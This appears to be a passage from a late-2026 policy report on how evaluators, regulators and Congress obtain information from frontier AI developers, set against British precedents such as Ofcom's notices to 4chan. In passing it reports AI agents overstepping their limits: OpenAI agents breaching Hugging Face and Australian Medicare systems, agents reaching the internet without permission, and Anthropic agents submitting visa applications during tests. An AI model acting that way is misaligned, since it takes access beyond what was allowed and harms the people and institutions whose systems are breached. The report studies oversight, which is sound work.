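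A mandatory report might not have added much, since SB 53 requires little more than a short statement, whereas METR's report is 91 pages long.

Goyal and colleagues mention that OpenAI agents also breached Australian government websites. OpenAI learned of the access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in August and told the government on 10 September, a delay of at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks. It had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so its practice was inconsistent. OpenAI may have needed time to work out what the agents had done in Australia, but the government could have used that time to look for damage itself.

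None of the three American state laws would have shortened the wait. Their deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, and the developer reports to a state agency. A separate duty to warn the victim would fill this gap better than a broader definition of an incident.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to go further and let outside evaluators, known in the industry as embedded evaluators, work inside their companies on a continuing basis. An investigator who arrives after an incident depends on the company's records, but an embedded evaluator can watch training and testing as they happen and might notice a problem before anyone outside is hurt.

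Evaluators were quick to set conditions for embedded work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose what access they received. It also says they should have no other significant business with the company and that their pay should not depend on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo, itself an evaluator, warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

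According to Reuters, the companies also feared that an evaluator's staff might carry secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since the same few organisations advise several competitors. But a ban on working for two companies at once would leave each company with fewer evaluators to choose from, and would make an evaluator more dependent on its only client. Supervision could also make employees less willing to speak openly.

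CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions. A contract could protect them by stating which staff may speak to evaluators and about what.

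Anthropic has carried out much of its pledge. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead. If that access includes compute records, METR will be able to see information that no American state agency has a clear right to demand.

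Accenture is a more doubtful choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. This appears to breach the Forum's condition on other commercial business. Anthropic was also discussing pilot projects with non-profits that would cover their own costs. That would avoid the problem but limit the work to what donors will fund.

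OpenAI acted later and promised less. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI signed first-phase agreements with four assessors on 16 November. He discusses Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. He welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to something broader, and it is too early to rule that out.

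For both companies, the developer and the evaluator agree on the scope, and the developer has most of the bargaining power because it decides whom to invite. If the developer withdraws access, the evaluator may have a claim under its contract and can complain publicly as far as its duty of confidentiality allows, but no regulator is responsible for restoring access.

### Review before release

Government reviewers also depend on developers' agreement. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, instructs a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for reviewing advanced models. Developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. According to TNW, a technology news site, this arrangement replaced a mandatory 90-day review.

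The government sets the scope, but outsiders cannot see it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would receive the details. Semafor reported that the decision was adding to industry concerns that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework. Prominent organisations on the left and right later asked for the framework's release in a letter first shared with Semafor. The results may stay secret too. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on models while they implement the order.

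It may be reasonable to keep some of this secret, because publishing a test of hacking skills could help a developer prepare its model for it. That does not justify hiding the rules on who takes part. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) compares the framework with export controls, under which the government has published the technical thresholds but kept its assessment methods classified. She wants developers to be able to predict whether a model is subject to review, to receive written reasons and to appeal. The order also leaves unclear when the 30 days begin and what happens when they run out.

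A developer that declines faces no penalty under the order, because a president cannot create one without a statute. De Mooy names the Defense Production Act, the basis of the Commerce Department's 2024 survey, as a possible way to compel developers, but the order does not rely on it.

In practice, a refusal could still be risky. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which in effect took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before the models returned. De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days. Fortune does not describe it as a punishment for refusing a review, but other developers could still infer that refusing is risky. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it launched GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model.

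This may be the least satisfactory way to obtain information. The companies cannot know what would happen if they refused, and outsiders cannot check whether the government applies the same rules to everyone. A modest fine for refusing a request whose purpose the government has stated would put less pressure on a developer than an unexplained export control, and a court could review the fine.

### The White House accord

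The accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Its central commitment on outside checks, as quoted by CNBC, is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The signatories had until the end of December to do so. They choose the auditor and agree the scope with it. A company that backed out would break a public promise but face no penalty under the accord.

The wording is loose enough that companies could comply in very different ways. One might give an evaluator months of access to training records, while another might pay a firm to review its policies for a week. Anthropic and OpenAI both connect their evaluators with the accord, so they can point to at least some action under it. The deadline for the other signatories had not passed by early December.

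| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | If the developer withdraws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI and the researchers; OpenAI chose the dates | The researchers lose access | Report published in August |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer and evaluator, by contract | Access ends; any remedy lies in the contract | METR at work inside Anthropic; OpenAI has signed four agreements for a first phase |
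| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Government group, in an unpublished framework | No penalty in the order, but possible pressure by other means | Framework complete since August |
| White House accord | Developer and the auditor it hires | Loss of reputation | Deadline at the end of December |

### Why agreement can work better than a demand

The Hugging Face investigation was fast. METR and Redwood published 44 days after the attack ended. The European Commission didn't send its specific questions about the summer's incidents until November. Legal powers take time to use, partly because the company's lawyers have to consider every answer.

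The researchers also had more access than many statutes would have given them. They read the agents' unedited reasoning, questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. An auditor in Illinois has no clear right to interviews or access to a model, and California's SB 53 gives outsiders no right to either.

Trust probably improved the answers. METR describes OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and several times the staff assembled data that the researchers had not initially known to ask for. A formal request has to specify the information in advance, and engineers who fear a fine may provide only what it specifies.

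These advantages depend on the developer wanting to cooperate, and OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to do so in July. Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, and refusing to let anyone investigate would have looked terrible. OpenAI had no such pressure in May, when its staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission, because nobody outside the company knew enough to ask questions.

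## Federal subpoenas and proposed information rights in the United States

By September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating several AI companies, and members of both houses of Congress had written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. The FTC and congressional committees can demand documents from a company without a new AI law, but if the company refuses, they depend on a court or a prosecutor to enforce the demand.

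### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September, which concerns unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). About two weeks later, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that these cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials and cites an unnamed Axios source who said the FTC also plans to question top executives and send demands to other companies. If a cloud provider received a demand, the FTC could compare the provider's records with the developer's.

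A company that objects to a civil investigative demand can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw it. If the FTC declines and the company still refuses, the agency has to ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. The judge decides only whether the demand is lawful and the material reasonably relevant to the investigation, a standard the Supreme Court set in 1950, and not whether the company broke consumer law. If the company disobeys the judge's order, it is in contempt of court. The law sets no time limit for these proceedings, and a dispute that goes to appeal can last more than a year. The company normally owes no fine for refusing before the court orders it to comply.

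The FTC can also order companies to file special reports under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. In January 2024, the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and gave them 45 days to respond. It asked about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, including competition for the resources needed to develop AI, and about what the companies had told other governments in related inquiries. With a similar order today, the FTC might obtain the answers that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the European Commission about the summer's incidents.

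The FTC Act penalises companies that fail to file a report required by a section 6(b) order. If a company still hasn't filed 30 days after the FTC notifies it of the default, it forfeits a fixed sum for each further day, and the government doesn't have to prove harm. But Congress set that sum at $100 in 1914, and even after adjustments for inflation it is only several hundred dollars.

The purpose of the current investigation limits what the FTC can demand. Incident logs are clearly relevant if a company told its customers that its systems were secure. Six months of compute records, which might reveal an undeclared model, would be harder to connect with unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. The White House accord could help the agency. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the FTC might be able to punish companies that break their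 public commitments. If a company announced that an outside auditor had checked its controls, but had kept the auditor away from the relevant records, the FTC could investigate the announcement as deceptive and demand those records itself.

The public doesn't know how Anthropic and OpenAI have answered the FTC's demands. The FTC confirmed the demands but declined to comment further on the investigation, and it normally keeps such replies confidential.

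### Letters and subpoenas from Congress

Members of Congress asked OpenAI for information by letter. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote on 9 September and set a deadline of 1 October, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). He noted that the METR and Redwood researchers could not query the main model behind the attack and that OpenAI had redacted details about it. He asked 16 questions, including why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw signs of rogue behaviour, and requested a list of every incident in which its agents had ever compromised a test environment or an outside system.

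OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply. Its spokesperson told AP that the company had investigated extensively and released a detailed report (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). That report covers one breach, so it is unlikely to answer a question about every incident since the company began.

House members had already asked OpenAI to supply internal incident logs by 24 August. OpenAI supplied some a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not neutral, but the dates are specific enough for OpenAI to dispute if they are wrong. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, complained that six days of supervised access for investigators OpenAI had picked was no substitute for publishing the information.

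OpenAI could miss these deadlines without breaking the law, because a letter from a member of Congress is only a request. To compel an answer, a committee or subcommittee has to issue a subpoena under its own rules. If the company defies a subpoena from the Senate, the chamber can vote to sue in the federal district court in Washington. The House can also authorise a lawsuit. Either chamber can instead refer the refusal for prosecution. Wilfully withholding subpoenaed papers from Congress is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, whether or not the papers reveal any harm. In practice, the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges.

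Enforcing a Senate subpoena is slow even when nearly every senator supports it. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website, in October 2015. He refused to hand over all the documents, and the Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to sue. A judge ordered him to comply that August, ten months after the subpoena. Hawley's subcommittee does not appear to have taken the first step of subpoenaing OpenAI.

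Hawley will also soon lose his position as chair. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Wiblin says Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. They will therefore choose the committee chairs from January. Wiblin wants the new Congress to question company staff under oath about which models they are training, how much compute they are using and whether they have hidden any embarrassing safety results. These are sensible questions, and Congress could ask them without passing a law that the president might veto. But a public hearing is a poor place to discuss security weaknesses, so members would have to take some of the testimony in private.

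### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley has also proposed a much stronger power. In September 2025, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part.

The energy secretary could ask a developer for any information "necessary to carry out the program". The bill's examples are the system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and "detailed information regarding the training" and architecture. The bill doesn't mention compute records, but the information about training would surely include the number of operations. It is less clear whether the duty covers records of unrelated experiments, because the examples all concern a particular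 advanced system. The bill would also require the department to recommend ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously, so Congress might later extend the duty to a company's whole computing capacity.

The department could argue that almost any record was "necessary", because the programme would cover so many subjects. It would study loss of control, deception and use by foreign adversaries, as well as the erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The bill doesn't require the department to state the purpose of a particular request, set a deadline or hear objections.

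A developer that refused would have to pay at least $1 million a day and could not release the system until it complied. A court could not reduce the fine below that minimum, even if the missing file was unimportant or the developer had an honest doubt about the request. The government would not have to prove harm. Nor would it have to prove that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, as the European Commission must.

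The fine could be ruinous for a small company. The bill has no revenue threshold, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. A start-up that retrained a large open model could owe the same minimum fine as OpenAI.

A duty to hand over model weights also creates a security risk. The bill provides for classified testing but contains no rules on where officials would keep the weights or who could copy them. General laws on classified information and trade secrets would offer some protection. It would be safer for the department to test the weights on the developer's own machines, as the European Commission's rules allow, and copy them only if a test required it.

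The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence from real tests before it decides how to regulate AI. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentator's blog post, argues that the duty to supply information and the fine would amount to "a de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly grow into an active one. The first claim is fair, since the bill bans the release of a system whose developer has not complied, but the bill does not let the department block a system for failing its tests. The bill does not address state laws, so it would leave the Illinois audit in place unless the two conflicted.

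### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The bill would rely on private auditors instead of a federal department. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license "independent verification organizations". Every developer with revenue above $500 million would have to hire one.

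The licensed auditor would check whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. The Illinois audit thoroughly covers only the first question. The second matters because a developer can easily follow a framework that requires very little.

Developers would have to grant auditors "sufficient access to company materials". The summary does not list compute records, test logs or model weights. "Sufficient" presumably means sufficient for the audit, which makes the standard similar to Illinois's "reasonably necessary". But the audit is broader than Illinois's, which would justify broader access. An auditor judging whether a framework is adequate might need the raw results of dangerous capability tests, as well as proof that the tests took place.

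The auditors would report to CAISI, and state attorneys general could choose to receive every report. In Illinois, the developer can redact the audit report before the state sees it. Officials would learn more under the bill than they do in Illinois, unless the final version allowed similar redactions.

The summary does not make clear what penalty applies for refusing an auditor. Its section on safety frameworks and incident reports lists fines of up to $1 million a day and court orders sought by federal or state attorneys general, but its section on auditors states only that auditors may refer violations to the attorneys general. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the fine as applying per violation, per day, which suggests that it may apply more broadly. The sponsors could remove the doubt by listing denial of access as a violation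 with its own fine. The summary does not make any of these penalties depend on harm.

Auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. This could persuade more firms to enter a risky business, but it would also give auditors one less reason to insist on seeing files that are hard to obtain. CAISI could partly offset this lost incentive by revoking the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or used obsolete methods.

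For three years, the draft would displace state laws that specifically target AI model development. It would not affect general laws or rules on how people use or deploy AI. The ban would probably cover much of the Illinois, California and New York acts, although developers and states could dispute whether it covers provisions that apply when a company releases a model. If Congress passed the draft in 2027, Illinois's auditors might have to wait until 2030 to use their right to records.

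The sponsors want uniform rules and think private auditors would be more agile than a federal regulator. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls the draft the most serious AI safety bill so far but reports that safety advocates disagree about whether it is good enough. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the displacement of state law a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Cato dislikes government licensing and prefers the White House accord's approach, under which companies can choose any auditor. That would keep the government from controlling who may audit, but it would also let a company choose an auditor that asks for little.

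### Disclosing how AI builds new models

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group in Washington, wants the government to see how far companies have automated their own research. The group set out this idea in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a framework from the group that would give officials a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

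The August blueprint would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports with a federal regulator. The reports would include "auditable metrics" and describe how humans oversee the automated work. Developers would also have to report a material change within four business days. The regulator would publish only annual totals for the industry.

The group's reason is that automated research could make models improve faster than the government can update its safety standards. A developer might follow a safety framework that had become obsolete within months. Regulators would therefore need to know how the research is changing, even if no model has yet failed a test. A useful metric might be the share of research computing that AI agents direct without a person approving each experiment. Calculating it would require compute records sorted by purpose, because a total for each finished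 model would not be enough.

Government examiners would also inspect each developer's practices continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. A safety incident or whistleblower complaint could lead to an additional examination. These inspections would help with the main weakness of the quarterly reports, which is that the company writes them.

The group doubts that private auditors could do this work yet, because it sees no healthy market for them. At first, the government would conduct all the examinations. Licensed private bodies could join later. In the final phase, the developer would choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign another, which would have less reason to please the developer. The group accepts that the government probably couldn't conduct every examination itself as the industry grows.

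The blueprint lets the government penalise noncompliance. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), the group's earlier letter to President Trump, recommends civil penalties for "administrative non-compliance", which would presumably include failing to file a report. The government would have to prove harm only for the most drastic measures. To keep an emergency order in force beyond 72 hours, it would have to petition a court and provide substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

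State laws could be stricter than the federal rules. A developer that met the federal standard would automatically satisfy equivalent or weaker state requirements, so it wouldn't have to do the same work twice.

### A spending threshold

The May letter proposed identifying companies by their spending or revenue instead of by computing operations. It would have covered any developer that spent at least $100 million on compute for frontier training in the preceding 12 months or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. The group argued that a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing it uses, so a threshold based on the model alone would soon be out of date.

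By August, the group had changed the test to cover only developers that had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Requiring both protects small companies but leaves a gap. A developer could spend billions on many training runs of 8 × 10^25 operations each and remain outside the rules, whereas the May test would have covered it. The blueprint would have the regulator review the compute threshold regularly, which could eventually close the gap.

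A spending threshold also needs accounting rules. Suppose training a model with 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours. If the developer rents the chips at $2 an hour, it spends $138 million. If it owns them and counts only $1.40 an hour for wear and electricity, its spending comes to about $97 million and falls below the threshold, provided it trains nothing else that year. The regulator would need to see both the chip-hours and how the developer priced them.

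### Prospects in December 2026

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Great American AI Act draft | Americans for Responsible Innovation's August blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand information | Energy secretary | Licensed auditors; CAISI receives their reports | Federal regulator and its examiners |
| Compute and safety items | Code, data, weights and training details | "Sufficient" company materials; incident reports | Measures of automated research and its oversight; incident reports |
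| Cost of refusal | At least $1 million a day and a ban on release | Up to $1 million a day for framework and reporting violations; unclear for refusing an auditor | Government penalties |
| Proof of harm | Not required | Not mentioned | Not required for reports |
| State laws | No provision | Displaces laws on model development for three years | Allows stricter state laws |
| Stage reached | Referred to a Senate committee | Discussion draft | Policy proposal |

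Congress had enacted none of the federal proposals by late November, according to Tam. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not moved past its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as of June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. It will expire with the current Congress in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trahan has since co-sponsored another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would put frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

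Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, may chair it in the new Congress. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that her framework would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder because it takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Trump opposes binding AI regulation.

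The administration might support a narrower measure. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. That case would probably fall outside the three states' narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

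The task force must make its recommendations by about 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October. It had apparently published no proposal by early December. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says the task force was told, among other things, to examine what agencies can do under their existing powers. Those powers include the Commerce Department's authority to send compulsory surveys under the Defense Production Act. The May letter had already asked the administration to use that Act to obtain reports on cybersecurity and weapons risks.

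## Two British precedents: Ofcom's information notices and the company auditor's right to information

No frontier developer seems to have refused outright to answer a formal demand under an AI law, so nobody knows how well the penalties for refusing would work. Two British laws from other fields give some idea. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand records from websites and apps, and Ofcom has fined the message board 4chan for ignoring two demands. The Companies Act lets a private auditor demand explanations from a company's staff, who commit an offence if they fail to give them. Neither law requires proof that a refusal harmed anyone.

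### How Ofcom's notices work

Under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can demand any information it requires to carry out its online safety functions, or to decide whether to use them. It does so in an information notice, which must describe the information, explain why Ofcom wants it, set a deadline and state the consequences of not complying. The demand must be proportionate to how Ofcom will use the information.

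Ofcom can send a notice to anyone who appears to hold the information or be able to generate it. According to The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026), this includes hosting companies and other suppliers. A similar power over AI would cover a developer's cloud provider.

Ofcom can require a company to generate information, so the company cannot refuse merely because it has no record of it. A similar power would have helped the European Commission in November, when the incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic did not give it an overall picture. A developer could count the breakouts in its existing logs or start measuring how heavily it uses its chips, but it could not produce a log of events that nobody recorded.

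Ofcom can also require some companies to let an authorised person watch their systems and algorithms remotely, in real time, after at least seven days' notice. Linklaters' *The UK’s Online Safety Act heats up* reports that in May 2026 Ofcom was exploring using this power to check companies' answers.

A company cannot refuse an Ofcom information notice on the ground that the information is secret. Ofcom's *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information under Section 100* (2025), its second demand to 4chan, required the company to supply everything requested, even if it was commercially sensitive or might harm 4chan's reputation. 4chan could withhold legally privileged material but had to explain why. Anyone who unlawfully discloses what Ofcom learns about a business commits a crime.

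Ofcom can fine a company that fails to comply with a notice up to £18 million or 10% of its relevant worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Failing to comply is also a criminal offence under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, although a company has a defence if it could not reasonably have met the deadline and has since taken all reasonable steps to comply. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager, who also commits an offence if the company commits one and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

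### 4chan's silence

Ofcom first wrote to 4chan on 27 March 2025 to offer a meeting and warn that a request was coming, according to Ofcom's *Provisional Decision* (2025). In its first notice, on 14 April, it gave the company 15 days to hand over its written assessment of the risk that users would come across illegal content, a record the Act obliged 4chan to keep. In a second notice, on 16 June, it asked for the site's worldwide revenue so that it could calculate any fine. 4chan answered neither, although its registered agent in Delaware confirmed that it had forwarded Ofcom's emails.

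Ofcom had to establish that the Act applied to 4chan, that it had served the notices properly and that 4chan had missed the deadlines. It did not have to prove that the site hosted anything illegal. The Act applies to foreign services with a significant number of British users. 4chan claimed more than 20 million visitors a month and told advertisers that 7% of its users were British, which would be about 1.4 million people. An outside estimate put the number at no more than 360,000, but Ofcom considered even that significant. It had served the notices by emailing the three contact addresses on 4chan's website, as the Act allows.

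In the provisional decision, Ofcom called a failure to supply information "inherently" serious because it hinders the regulator's work. Ofcom considered harm only when it set the fine, and the harm it described was that it could not assess whether 4chan protected its users.

Ofcom confirmed the breaches on 13 October 2025, according to its *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). It fined 4chan £20,000, plus £100 for each further day without an answer, up to 60 days. In a reply to a member of the public, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom said it had imposed the full £6,000 in daily penalties. 4chan therefore cannot have supplied everything by 12 December, and there is no public sign that it has done so since.

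Under Ofcom's guidelines, a fine should be high enough that breaking the law is not more profitable than complying with it. Ofcom thought that 4chan had saved only the negligible cost of replying. But a company may also stay silent because an honest answer would reveal a worse breach. In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for not using effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. That is 20 times the total it was fined for not replying, so a company with damaging records might prefer to withhold them and pay the smaller fine.

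Failing to answer Ofcom didn't protect 4chan from the larger fines, because anyone can visit the site and see whether it checks ages. A regulator cannot check a frontier developer's internal models that way, so if the developer doesn't answer, the regulator might have no case to bring. An AI law should therefore set the penalty for not answering close to the penalty for the breach it could hide. The EU's AI Act sets the same maximum for both.

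4chan's refusal to disclose its revenue also left Ofcom unable to take the company's finances into account. The alternative maximum fine of £18 million still applied, but if a law capped fines only as a percentage of revenue, a company could withhold the figure needed to calculate its maximum fine.

### Collecting the fine

The forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025. According to Mondaq's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*, they argued that Ofcom had bypassed a legal assistance treaty by emailing its demands, and that the Online Safety Act violated their constitutional rights, including free speech and protection from unreasonable searches.

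Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom has immunity as part of a foreign state (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He did not decide the constitutional claims. He explained that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (The Straits Times, *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*).

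This protection could be strong. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), quotes the judge as saying that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and do not necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties. The remarks are not binding, because the case was not about collecting the fine, but they give Ofcom little reason to expect an American court to enforce it.

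In October 2026 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, it would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the fines. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes an account by the political blog Guido Fawkes that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines under the Act. Four of the sites had blocked British users, and three were still running unchanged. Ofcom has declined to say whether 4chan paid, but 4chan almost certainly did not, given its lawyer's account.

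Byrne also writes that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He regards these orders as censorship and has no obvious motive to understate the resistance to them. If his count is right, open defiance is rare even among companies that Ofcom would struggle to punish. He wants Congress to pass the GRANITE Act, which would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January. Such a law might also expose a foreign AI regulator to lawsuits in America, depending on how Congress defined censorship.

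### Companies that answer or go to court

A company that replies can still be fined far more than 4chan was. In July 2024, under older rules for video-sharing platforms, Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million for giving inaccurate figures on how many people used its parental controls. TikTok had reported the error to Ofcom on its own initiative, but did not supply accurate data until more than seven months after the original deadline. The fine included a 25% discount because TikTok accepted the findings and settled.

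TikTok's fine was about 94 times the £20,000 that Ofcom imposed on 4chan for not answering. The difference in the companies' sizes probably explains most of this, and wrong figures can mislead a regulator, whereas it would notice a missing answer. Still, a company that reads about both cases might conclude that cooperating is more expensive than not answering. An AI regulator could counter this impression by giving substantial credit for errors that a developer reports and corrects quickly, and by imposing larger fines for failing to answer than Ofcom did.

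Other large platforms have challenged Ofcom's demands in court instead of ignoring them. In February 2026 Ofcom asked Meta, TikTok and X for detailed data on how they moderate content. LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* reports that this included how much material they had acted against, how many users had been exposed to it and how appeals had turned out. The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog over online safety* reports that X called the request the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and said it would cost millions of pounds.

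The High Court rejected the challenge on 30 October, in the first judgment on Ofcom's power under section 100. The Legal 500 explains that Ofcom decides what information it requires, and a court will intervene only if that decision is irrational. Ofcom does not need to have "a specific task" in mind, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in *Ofcom need not name a 'specific task' to demand platform data* by Rebel News, an outlet critical of the regulator.

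The judges decided for themselves whether the notices were proportionate. The companies' argument failed for lack of evidence because they had not separated the extra cost of answering the notices from what they already had to spend on complying with the Act. A developer that objected to a demand for six months of compute records would need to show how much work the demand added to keeping its usual logs. The court left open whether repeated requests could together become excessive.

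These companies could contest the notices without first refusing to answer and risking a fine. The EU's AI Act gives providers no separate procedure for contesting information requests. But the British procedure took more than eight months, which would be a long wait if the developer could withhold its answer until the judgment.

### The company auditor's right

As in Illinois, a company's auditor is a private firm that the company pays, but the *Companies Act 2006* gives the auditor rights that do not depend on the contract. Section 499 entitles the auditor to see the company's books, accounts and vouchers (supporting documents such as invoices) "at all times". The auditor can also require directors, employees, British subsidiaries and anyone who holds the company's books to provide whatever information or explanations the auditor "thinks necessary". The Illinois test of what is "reasonably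 necessary" leaves a developer more room to dispute the auditor's judgement.

Employees have had this duty only since a 2004 law. Its first part, *Auditors, accounts, directors' liabilities and investigations*, replaced an older rule that applied to the company's officers. An AI auditor would also need the right to get information from employees, because the engineer who ran a test often knows more about it than any director. Under the law, prosecutors cannot use people's answers against them, except in a case about lying to the auditor or withholding information, and nobody has to disclose legally privileged material.

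Under section 501 of the *Companies Act 2006*, anyone who fails to comply with the auditor's demand without delay commits an offence, unless it was not reasonably practicable to provide the information. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the accounts were wrong, that an investor lost money or that the person meant to obstruct the audit. Knowingly or recklessly giving the auditor materially misleading, false or deceptive information is a more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

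The maximum fine for failing to answer is only £1,000, though a criminal record may worry a director more than the money. The auditor's better option is to ask a court for an injunction, a right the Act preserves. A person who disobeys an injunction can go to prison for contempt. The Illinois Act gives its auditors no such remedy.

### Reporting what the auditor could not see

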